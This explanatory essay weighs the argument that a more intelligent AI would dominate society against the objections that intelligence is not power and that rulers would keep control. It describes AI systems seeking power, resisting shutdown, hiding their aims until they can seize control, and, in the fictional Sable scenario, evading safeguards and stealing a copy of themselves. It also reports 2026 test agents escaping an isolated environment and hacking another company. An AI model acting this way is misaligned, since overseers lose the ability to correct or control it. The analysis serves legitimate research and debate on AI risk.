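# Would a more intelligent AI come to dominate society? The argument, and the objection that rulers would keep power

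## What is claimed, what is objected, and what the words mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day far exceed human intelligence, and people disagree over who would then be in charge. Some expect that such an AI would end up controlling society, much as humans came to control the fate of other animals, and that people could lose their say over the future or even their lives. Critics raise two objections. One is that intelligence is not what gives power. They argue that the people who run countries and companies are seldom the cleverest people in them, so a machine would not come to run anything merely by being cleverer still. The other is that presidents, generals and company owners already control the laws, the weapons and the electricity supply, and would not hand any of it to a machine.

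The two objections are independent. Someone who thinks that intelligence brings power may still trust rulers to keep AI under tight control, and someone who thinks it doesn't may still fear that rulers will hand authority to AI for convenience.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down the arguments that speakers on AI risk have made, separates two versions of the claim. The first is about the gap in intelligence. A vastly more intelligent machine can model, predict and exploit people, who therefore cannot control it or bargain with it. Six chains of argument from four speakers take this form. The second version, about goals, is more common, with 14 chains from 12 speakers. In this version, the machine pursues goals that have no place for humans and displaces them in the process. This argument needs a premise about what an AI would try to do, as well as one about how able it would be.

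### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of mental work that people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10 per cent, and a system that scores 100 per cent is an AGI. The ten include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, several kinds of memory, vision, hearing and speed. The test deliberately excludes physical skill and covers social skill only through other abilities, for instance in tasks on working out what somebody else believes. It does not measure whether anyone trusts the system, obeys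 it or gives it money, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score does not directly predict economic effects.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It also faults a similar definition from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for leaving out physical tasks such as moving about. The objection about generality matters little for the question of control, because machines would be competing with humans and would need to match them at what humans do, whether or not those abilities count as general. The omission of physical tasks matters more, because a system that can't do them has to get people or robots to act for it.

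Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental tasks that matter. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who included scientific creativity, strategic planning and social skills among those tasks. A machine that outdid every living mathematician but was hopeless at negotiation would therefore not qualify. If a superintelligence is by definition better than any politician at politics, the objection that physicists do not run the world does not answer the claim that a superintelligence would come to dominate society. The objection does apply to the assumption that the AI now being built, which excels at mathematics and programming, is bound to become superintelligent.

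### Power, takeover, disempowerment and extinction

Power is the means to bring about what one wants, such as money, authority, allies, weapons and information. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) observes that few versions of the argument that AI would seek power include much discussion of what power is. The philosopher Adam Bales is an exception. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), he separates "power-to", the capacity to do things, from "power-over", the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. When one party holds illegitimate power over another, the other has by definition lost something. But someone can gain power-to without anyone else losing. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich, and the patients gain as well.

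So "AI systems will gain power" does not by itself imply "people will lose it". The arguments for the first statement concern power-to, since they are about what helps an AI reach its goals. The second also needs some reason why the AI would use its power against people. Bales gives two possible reasons: human labour might be useful to an AI, and people left to themselves might shut it down or build a rival.

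An AI takeover occurs when AI systems gain decisive control over society against people's will. A general who used AI to stage a coup would disempower nearly everybody, but that would be a human seizure of power, not an AI takeover. Human disempowerment is broader and occurs when people as a whole lose the ability to steer their future, whether suddenly or gradually. Bales divides it into domination (AI systems hold illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people can no longer build decent daily lives, with food, shelter and company) and disenfranchisement (humans have no influence over the course of civilisation). The dispute is mostly about disenfranchisement, which could happen even to people who live in complete comfort.

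Extinction means that every human dies. "Existential risk", a common term in this literature, is broader. The philosopher Toby Ord, as quoted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), defines it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. That can include permanent disempowerment, even if everyone stays alive. Extinction would also end human influence, and losing influence removes a safeguard against extinction, because people who care about humanity's survival no longer make the decisions that affect it.

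Disempowerment need not involve extinction. Suppose that AI systems seize control but still have a use for human workers. They pay wages and ban the few technologies people could use to threaten them. Daily life continues, but elections and strikes no longer change anything important. Bales points out that this arrangement requires AI strong enough to rule but weak enough to benefit from human labour or be threatened by human resistance. It might be temporary or never come about.

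Humans could also be disempowered without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an economy in which firms replace workers with AI because their competitors do. Wages have made up roughly 60 per cent of US national income for over a century; in this scenario that share drifts towards zero. People live on investments, redistribution or a basic income, possibly better than they do today. But AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions, and production serves human wishes less and less. The outcome results from many acts of delegation, each of which gave an AI system the authority to decide or act on someone's behalf.

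This is gradual disempowerment, and it is a problem for the objection that rulers would guard their position, because it never requires a ruler to surrender power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual accounts and finds that they all assume technical progress will continue without interruption. If that assumption is wrong, the scenario is less likely but still a coherent possibility.

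### Two senses of intelligence

Much of the disagreement comes from two senses of the word "intelligence". In the narrow sense, it means cognitive ability, the skill at reasoning, learning and solving problems that tests measure. In the broad sense, it means goal-achieving ability, by whatever means. The researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the broad sense its standard form in 2007, when they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

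In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts offering the broad definition in a conversation. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. By the same standard, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel concluded that he had defined intelligence as power. The narrow definition avoids this result, but under it the most powerful people are plainly not the most intelligent. Patel argues that companies make AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as programming, and that getting better at those tasks has no strong connection with power. He does not deny that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives.

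Those who expect AI to take control tend to use the broad sense deliberately. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) predicts human extinction, treat intelligence as the work of predicting the world and steering it. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of the book's online supplement, they compare it to an engine. Rocket motors and hamster wheels have little in common inside, but both count as engines because of what they do. Another page, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, uses the example of the chess program Stockfish. A human opponent cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. Likewise, they argue, the smarter an AI is, the more confidently we can predict that it will reach whatever outcome it is steering toward.

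If intelligence means the ability to reach goals in the real world, which is the broad sense, the prediction that a more intelligent AI would dominate society is close to true by definition. An AI better at this than all of humanity would get its way wherever its goals conflicted with ours, but whether anyone will build one is an open question. In the narrow sense, intelligence means cognitive ability. Machines already have superhuman cognitive ability in some fields, and whether it brings power is an open empirical question. An argument is mistaken if it measures progress in the narrow sense and draws its conclusion in the broad one.

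The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a related charge in 2021. In their view, people who call superintelligence uncontrollable mean general intelligence, a full set of human-like abilities, whereas people who say it could have any goal mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason in the service of a given goal. They argue that a machine with general intelligence could also reflect on ethics, and might drop a monstrous goal. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that he could hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. An AI that wanted only paperclips would judge a proposed change of goal by the number of paperclips it would yield, and would normally decline. This is a fair answer to Müller and Cannon, though it may fail if there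 are moral truths that would move any sufficiently intelligent mind, a possibility Häggström leaves open. It does not answer Patel's point, because every cognitive skill may serve some goal without helping to win authority over other people.

### From Turing to the present

The claim dates from the early years of the digital computer. In a talk for BBC radio, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), the mathematician Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing did not explain how machines that think better would come to rule, and critics now dispute this step.

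Turing also gave an early version of the reply. In a BBC lecture on 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said that people might keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", though humanity would still feel greatly humbled. *Mocking AI Panic* takes the remark as a joke with some common sense in it, and Turing did compare the danger to that of being overtaken by the pig or the rat. But he added that the danger from machines was much closer and was "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

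The idea was little known until Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set it out at book length. Within a year, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk were voicing similar worries.

For most of this history, such machines did not exist. As of December 2026, AI systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers alone or in large teams. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and more than a billion people use AI. Between May and July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated software environment found unexpected ways to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI understood what had happened only afterwards. This is very far from controlling a society, but people in ordinary jobs now have to decide how much authority to give such systems and how to take it back.

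### The kinds of evidence

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so all the evidence is indirect. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the case for AI systems seeking power in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cites her conclusion. After setting out the argument and the two objections in full, this report covers precedents: other species, conquests, and servants who took power from their masters. These are real transfers of control, but none involved a machine. Next are statistics on whether more intelligent people hold more power, which test the link directly but only over the narrow range of human ability. The report then covers measurements of the capability gap, which is the difference in ability between humans and machines on some stated measure, and experiments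 on whether AI can turn ability into influence over people. After that, it covers what governments, armies and firms have already delegated to AI, the evidence that bears most closely on the objection that rulers would keep power. Surveys of experts and the public come last because they record what people believe about all these subjects.

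## The argument from greater intelligence to control of society

The case for expecting a superintelligence to end up in control of society rests on five premises:

1. AI systems will come to exceed humans in ability.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals of their own, which their makers did not intend.
3. Gaining power helps with most goals, so these systems will tend to seek it.
4. In a conflict over power, the side with greater ability tends to win.
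5. Once AI systems have won enough power, people lose control.

Some critics reject premise 1 because they doubt that machines will ever match people in every area. Premise 2 fails if AI systems remain tools with no lasting aims, or if developers learn to give them the right aims. The philosophers Thorstad and Gallow have disputed premise 3.

The objection that intelligence is not power challenges premise 4. In Patel's version, the link between premises 1 and 4 is weak because "ability" may not mean the same thing in both. The objection that rulers would keep power also challenges premise 4, but it concerns an earlier stage. An AI needs money, machines or access to important systems before it can contest anything, and on this view nobody in charge would let it have them.

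Premise 5 gets the least attention. Bales notes that most writers on takeover try to show that AI systems might gain vast power, and say much less about why humans would lose theirs.

### The second species argument

A shorter argument for the same conclusion leaves out goals and power-seeking. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) gives it in three steps. First, humans dominate other animals, and have driven some to extinction, mainly because humans have greater cognitive abilities. Second, if another "species" appeared with greater abilities than ours, we would therefore lose control over the future. Third, AI will be that species.

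Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook, calls this the gorilla problem, the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. Bostrom used the same analogy in a 2015 talk (transcript on Amara) to answer people who say we could simply switch a dangerous AI off. He said that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to switch humanity off, and pretended to choke to show that humans do have an off switch. He argued that the other species never managed it because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this much better. Earlier in the talk, he said that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man, yet its fate depends more on what humans do than on what chimpanzees do.

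One weakness of the comparison is that people start with advantages over AI that chimpanzees never had over humans. People build AI systems, can inspect them and control their electricity supply.

The argument also generalises from a single case. AI Impacts points out that elephants are far more intelligent than moths without dominating them, and that calculators don't dominate people despite being better at arithmetic. Human dominance may owe more to culture than to individual brains, and evidence on apes and humans can help to test this. The researcher Joe Carlsmith, who often uses the argument when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, calls it "very far from airtight logic". The argument also doesn't entirely avoid the question of goals. In Richard Ngo's version, humanity loses its place if the AIs "don't want to obey us", so premise 2 is still needed.

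### Ability and goals

Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. MIRI's 2025 statement, *The Problem*, defends premise 1 by arguing that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days, without seeing any human games. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, while an AI can grow by connecting more chips. Bales adds that AI tools help to build better AI and that profits from AI pay for more research, but he warns that diminishing returns could weaken both feedback loops. Go is also a favourable example, since it has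 fixed rules and a program can play itself millions of times, whereas nobody can practise running a country that way.

In premise 2, having a goal only means that a system keeps steering towards some outcome and changes its plans when something gets in the way, as Stockfish does in chess. MIRI argues that finishing long, complicated tasks is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, because both require persistence in the face of obstacles. AI companies train their systems to do such tasks.

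Showing that the AI's goals will be the wrong ones takes a further argument. Developers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for surviving and reproducing but produced creatures that crave ice cream. Kraus (2025) objects in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, that evolution had no engineers who could pause the process, test the results and make changes. MIRI doubts that testing would help enough, because an AI that cannot take over is in a different situation from one that can, just as watching someone play a board game shows little about whether they would abuse real power. The trouble with this reply is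 that it could be fully tested only by putting an AI in a position to take over, which everyone wants to avoid.

### Why power helps with most goals

Whatever its goal, an agent will usually achieve it better with more money, information and computing power, and it can't act once someone has switched it off. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) developed this into the idea of instrumental convergence, which is that some intermediate aims are useful for so many final aims that we can predict an agent will pursue them without knowing its final aims. The standard examples are staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources, most of which are forms of power.

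Tarsney (2025) examines the idea mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. The agent scores each outcome between 0 and 1 and picks the strategy with the highest expected score. Tarsney draws the scores at random, favouring no outcome in advance, to represent our ignorance of the agent's goals.

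Tarsney then proves that most agents tend to choose power in this sense. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first, because it gives nothing up and the extra lotteries may include the one it likes best. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would take some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can still do nothing, and so get whatever would have happened without it. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore it. Gallow had objected that if power means the ability to achieve your ends, it is useful by definition. Tarsney's definition avoids this objection because it does not mention the agent's own ends.

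But he denies that power can rank every pair of options, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose an agent must choose between two positions, with ten possible outcomes. In the first position, it can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, which leaves 1/12 for each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will choose the first position, where it can rule that outcome out, while one that likes only one outcome will choose the second, where the probability of getting it is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Neither position is simply more powerful, so nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

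This limit matters less for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. No such agent would prefer another position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. An AI with a good chance of it would be tempted, unless its prospects were already excellent or trying would mean sacrificing a great deal. In a world of many rivals, where nobody has a realistic hope of near-total control, the theorems predict little. Premise 3 therefore depends on premise 4, because how strongly an AI would be drawn to power depends on how easily it could win.

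Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones, and he accepts that training might produce systems with no inclination to seek power. But he says that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

### How an AI that starts with nothing could gain power

A new AI owns nothing and commands nobody, so premise 4 needs an explanation of how ability turns into power. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* says an AI's behavior would depend on its power relative to people's: a weak AI might obey people, an AI about as powerful as people might trade with them, and a stronger one might take control.

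The economist Joshua Gans built a model of the process. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from the "jungle" economy of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which people get goods by force instead of exchange. Each person has a strength s between 0 and 1, and anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Gans adds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has no resources and a strength of zero, but it can buy strength. Reaching strength y costs c(y), and each further increase costs at least as much as the last. At strength y, the AI can seize everything that weaker people own. If f(s) is what a person of strength s owns, the AI chooses y to maximise what it seizes minus what it spends:

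∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI gains by overtaking the next person up as long as that person owns more than it costs to overtake them, that is, while f(y) > c′(y). If this holds at every level of strength, the AI overtakes everyone and takes everything. Suppose that people own 100 units in total, spread evenly over strengths from 0 to 1. If reaching strength y costs 40y² units, the AI overtakes everyone, spends 40 units and keeps 60. If it costs 100y², the AI stops halfway. It seizes 50 units, spends 25 and leaves the stronger half of humanity alone, because overtaking any of them would cost more than that person owns.

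Each increase also requires resources, which the AI must draw from what it has already taken. At the start it has taken nothing, so the first step must require no resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually explain this first step by supposing that the AI persuades people or trades services with them.

Intelligence does not appear in the formula, so it matters only if it lowers c, the cost of strength. Both objections are claims about this cost. If intelligence is not what gives power, greater intelligence does little to lower c. If rulers guard their position, the cost rises steeply near the top, and there may never be a free first step.

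The model leaves out much of what protects powerful people. Nobody in it can form a coalition, and nobody loses anything by using power. A real president is strong because thousands of people act together on the president's orders, so an AI that could overpower any one human might still lose to an army. But the same restriction prevents the AI from recruiting human allies, so it is unclear whether leaving out coalitions favours the AI or the rulers.

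Gans himself concludes that a superintelligent paperclip AI would get its metal by trade, leaving humans no worse off. He also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining strength requires an AI that specialises in gaining strength. The paperclip AI then has the same problem with this specialist that people have with the paperclip AI. The specialist would be stronger than its maker, would have a different goal and would take its maker's resources along with everyone else's. A superintelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and never switch the specialist on. Programming the specialist to hand over its gains would not help, because the specialist could never be sure that it had enough power and would keep spending resources on more.

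All this depends on the first assumption. Gans concedes that the argument for a takeover applies again if a single AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal, and he leaves open whether an AI can do this. An AI could also run more copies of itself, and copies with the same goal would not have the conflict of interest that his result requires.

### From AI gaining power to people losing it

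Premise 5 does not follow from the other four, because an AI can gain the capacity to do things without anyone else losing it. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes a contest when people want different things and will not give way. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* illustrates how scarcity can create a contest even between compatible goals. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both get what they want, unless there is too little energy for both projects.

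Bales describes two ways AI could gain at humanity's expense. In one, AI systems take control of people. This requires abilities in what he calls the Goldilocks zone, where AI is strong enough to rule people but still has something to gain or fear from them. A steadily improving AI may pass through this zone, if the zone exists at all. AI must also gain more from force than from trade. Nations often gain more from trade than from war, and people attacked by one AI could fight back with help from other AIs.

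In the other scenario, AI systems take the land, energy and materials that people need. The Goldilocks zone is irrelevant here, because a system can take resources from people who are neither useful nor dangerous to it. Whether it does so depends on the scope of its goals. A trading system with one minute to advise on one share purchase gains nothing from owning the world, but a system built to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, can always use more resources. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop such broad goals.

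Bales ends with ten claims that bear on the outcome. One is that humans will voluntarily hand substantial power to AI systems with goals, which the objection about rulers denies. Not all ten need to be true for people to lose control, and the loss would not be certain even if all ten were. He thinks the case is relatively strong given Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions, but he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

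### Rapid seizure and slow accumulation

On the same premises, people could lose control within days or over decades. In a rapid seizure, one AI system or a coordinated group of them quickly becomes far more capable than people, hides its aims, and acts once it is confident of winning. In slow accumulation, AI systems acquire money, contracts and responsibilities over many years, perhaps entirely within the law, until people can no longer take them back.

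The rapid route depends mostly on premise 4. If an AI can steal what it needs, rulers' reluctance to hand it over offers little protection. But this route requires the AI's abilities to grow very fast. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) surveys critics of that assumption, who point to diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and physical limits on how far a system can improve itself.

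The slow route requires less ability and no fight, but it does require people to keep delegating for years while they are still free to stop. The objection that rulers would refuse is therefore most relevant here. Gradual disempowerment is a version of this route that does not need premises 2 and 3, because it does not depend on any AI seeking power.

Delegation and seizure can also combine. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike. In that case, years of ordinary delegation would put it in a position to seize power.

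### Yudkowsky and Soares, and the step to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the rapid version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that every person on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks this thesis into four claims, all of which must hold. Three of them are that current techniques can reach superintelligence, that the resulting systems will not have goals compatible with human survival, and that the first lethal failure is final. The claim about finality goes beyond the five premises. It implies that engineers would lose their usual chance to learn from failure.

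MIRI explains why the AI would win by picturing a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week, and they would beat us for the same reason a modern army would beat a medieval one. MIRI accepts that experiments would not speed up as much as thought, just as a car 100 times faster does not make a shopping trip 100 times shorter. It expects the AI to avoid much of this delay through careful planning, simulations and very small machines that work quickly.

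The book illustrates this with a fictional AI called Sable, which evades its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually builds microscopic factories that reproduce themselves. Kraus replies that many of these steps offer a chance to stop Sable, for example through better security at AI companies and laboratories, or by having cheap AI models watch the more capable ones. Kraus also finds it implausible that Sable's makers do no real safety testing and that nobody suspects an AI caused the pandemic.

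MIRI gives three reasons why losing control to an AI would lead to people's deaths, even if the AI had no malice toward them. It could use the air, water, sunlight and matter that people depend on. It could kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence with different goals. Or its industry could grow so fast that waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable.

People might survive if they were worth trading with. According to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, someone who is better at everything still gains by trading with someone who is worse. MIRI answers that the law does not hold when the stronger side gains more by taking than by trading. For example, once cars could do the work of horses, people stopped keeping most horses and turned the surplus into glue.

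People might also survive if the AI cared about them slightly. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so the AI would lose almost nothing by sparing it. Yudkowsky argues that asking for that light is like asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which he would refuse. The comparison shows that a request can be refused even when it is tiny relative to what the giver has. But rich people give far more than $77 to causes they care about, so it does not show that a superintelligence would give nothing. The outcome depends on whether the AI would care about people, and in what way. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the book's online supplement, argues that slight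 care could still end badly, because an AI that preserved people might alter them to suit its other preferences.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at upwards of 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively. Anyone that confident must accept the five premises and also expect an AI with nearly unlimited appetites and no effective regard for people. Bales describes a less deadly outcome. If humans kept weapons that could survive a first attack and strike back, even a purely selfish AI might decide that the Earth was not worth the risk and take the rest of the galaxy instead. Everyone would still be alive, but humanity would have lost nearly all influence over the future.

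## The objection that intelligence is not power

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in a social media post that humans would still be the "apex species" after AI became more intelligent than they are. He said the main fallacy in the debate about existential risk was equating intelligence with dominance. The smartest people do not dominate the rest, he wrote, and they are not the ones who most want to. He described the wish to dominate as a separate drive, which evolved in some social animals because they live in hierarchies. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have it, but orangutans, which are clever but not social, do not. Politicians and business leaders often employ people smarter than themselves, and most of those people have no desire to take the boss's place. LeCun expected engineers to design AI to be like such employees.

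The psychologist Steven Pinker made the point about drives in 2015, when he complained that stories of AI catastrophe project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence (quoted in Scientific American).

LeCun claims in his post that a smart AI would not want to rule, and that being smart would not be enough to rule. The first claim bears on premises 2 and 3 of the argument for takeover, and the second on premise 4. The first claim does not answer the argument as its defenders put it, because their premise is that power is useful for most goals, not that AI inherits a desire for rank. The example of orangutans shows that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, but it does not show what an intelligent agent would do if people stood in the way of its goal.

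The writer Karl von Wendt replied that LeCun had assumed AI systems and people would never have conflicting goals. Neither would then need to dominate the other, but LeCun offered no method for building such systems beyond the assurance that "we will". Von Wendt grants that people win conflicts with connections, money, rank, ruthlessness and even good looks, as well as intelligence, but AI has other advantages, such as speed, memory and the ability to copy itself. He also points out that dictators often start out on someone else's staff. An AI might gain power most easily by doing exactly what people expect of it, until they have willingly handed it so many decisions that it no longer needs their consent.

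This reply works even for a single AI, if it is well placed and can hide its aims. It also means that examples of loyal staff are weak evidence that rulers would keep power, since a loyal subordinate and a patient usurper behave alike for years.

### Authority and trust

Patel's version of the objection leaves motive aside. He argues that Stalin counts as a genius if intelligence is defined broadly, but that intelligence in the narrow sense is only weakly linked to power. He suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with cognitive ability than with height.

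The first half of the dilemma is less damaging than it looks. Legg and Hutter's definition covers a wide range of environments, and Stalin's power came from one position in one state. In another country, without a party or a secret police, he might have achieved very little. Goal-achieving ability is what someone could achieve from many different starting points, while power is what they can achieve from where they are. Someone can have power without much ability, as when a fool inherits a throne, so it is a real question whether ability tends to produce power.

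Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes the related objection that Yudkowsky and Soares merge understanding with acting when they define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. An AI might know which official would take a bribe but have no money to offer one.

The second half of the dilemma rests on Patel's view that power in the real world comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us about this because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning and little else. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives its president a great deal of authority. An AI would not gain that authority just by being better at strategy than anyone in the White House.

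Drawing on the economist Garett Jones, Patel says that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, but a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. He says this is because smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can organise projects as complex as making semiconductors. Some of the correlation may run the other way, since rich countries can afford better schools and food. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Patel concludes that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, and that no single AI will do so by outthinking everyone.

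This mechanism differs from the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but it is not obviously safer. If automated firms outcompete all others, most people lose their economic influence, as in gradual disempowerment. Whether humanity as a whole loses it depends on whether the human owners still direct the firms.

A reader of Patel's essay replied that an AI could learn social skill too. A genius physicist may be an idiot about people, the reader wrote, while Trump has authority but little sense of what physics and technology would let him do with it. Humans can combine such talents only by working in groups, and power goes to whoever directs the group. An AI could have both talents at once, in thousands of cooperating copies. The point about social skill requires only a more capable AI, which Patel accepts is possible. But authority doesn't depend only on skill, because no AI can stand for president,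 however socially skilled, and it would have to work through a human who can.

### Shared knowledge and social position

Katja Grace of AI Impacts set out a longer form of the objection in 2022. She asks the reader to compare Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Intelligence produced much of what Bob has, but most of it was other people's, and they saved up the results over generations. Individual human-level intelligence without that inheritance gets you, in Grace's words, "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". An AI that merely matched one human mind would therefore be nowhere near matching humanity. (Comparisons between apes and humans test this account of human success.)

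AI systems can read most of what people have written down, and Grace guesses that they will absorb it and coordinate with each other better than humans do. If so, the importance of culture favours AI. But people also learn by copying habits and working side by side, and a factory owner benefits from know-how that nobody has written down. What people get from society also depends on their place in it, such as whether they have a job, a vote or anyone who listens to them. Humans may choose to give AI systems none of these.

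Grace next argues that someone twice as clever as everybody else earns a larger share of the same technology, not technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took a hundred thousand people several years, even though the mathematician John von Neumann worked on it. So we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to produce better weapons than a whole arms industry. Grace allows an exception for achievements that depend on the best mind in a field. If the best mathematicians can solve problems up to difficulty nine, then society as a whole cannot solve a ten, and the first AI to do so has overtaken everyone at once. AI's success with famous open problems in mathematics fits this exception, so it is poor evidence about weapons or politics.

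Income matters too. Humans can gain a larger share of society's wealth by selling their work, but when an AI works, its owner gets the money. An AI with no wages or property cannot accumulate wealth, although one that wrote advertisements might still insert material that served its own aims.

Grace lists money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness as things that, like intelligence, help people win power. She knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence should eventually outweigh a disadvantage in all the others. She notes that people with high IQs earn only modestly more than others, and that Mensa, the society for such people, is not a major force in the world. She doubts that humans are too alike in ability for this evidence to tell us much. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while rough guesses put amateurs only 400 to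 2,800 points above random play. The human range in chess is therefore wide, though it may not be in other skills.

Suppose that Charlotte is more intelligent than David, but David starts with far more resources. Charlotte overtakes him only if her intelligence keeps her resources growing faster than his. If she starts with a millionth of David's resources and hers grow by 10 per cent a year relative to his, she needs about 145 years to catch up. If they double relative to his every year, she needs about 20. The best reply to Grace is therefore that AI thinks and works much faster than people do. This reply doesn't depend on there being many AIs, but it applies only to activities in which thinking is the slow part. An AI can trade shares at high speed, but a power station takes years to build however fast its designer thinks.

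Grace also objects that most of the argument for AI takeover applies to corporations. They pursue goals, have abilities far beyond any individual's and seek power, and nobody knows how to make their goals match the public's exactly. By the same reasoning, they should be about to destroy humanity or take control of its future. They do cause harm, but people and governments have mostly kept it within limits. One could answer that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that they are not smart or coherent enough to take over. Grace replies that the argument about AI then needs premises about these differences.

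Its defenders can supply such premises. A corporation's staff think at human speed, and it cannot copy its best engineer. To carry out a crime, it needs employees who are willing to take part and keep quiet. A company staffed by copies of one AI might have none of these limits. This reply depends on there being many copies, because a single AI could not replace a whole workforce. It also applies only to organisations that no longer need people, which are still rare. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

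### People who use AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that human power has grown because knowledge and tools have improved, while human biology has barely changed since prehistory. In a sense, they say, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with people without technology. They regard AI as one more tool, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it.

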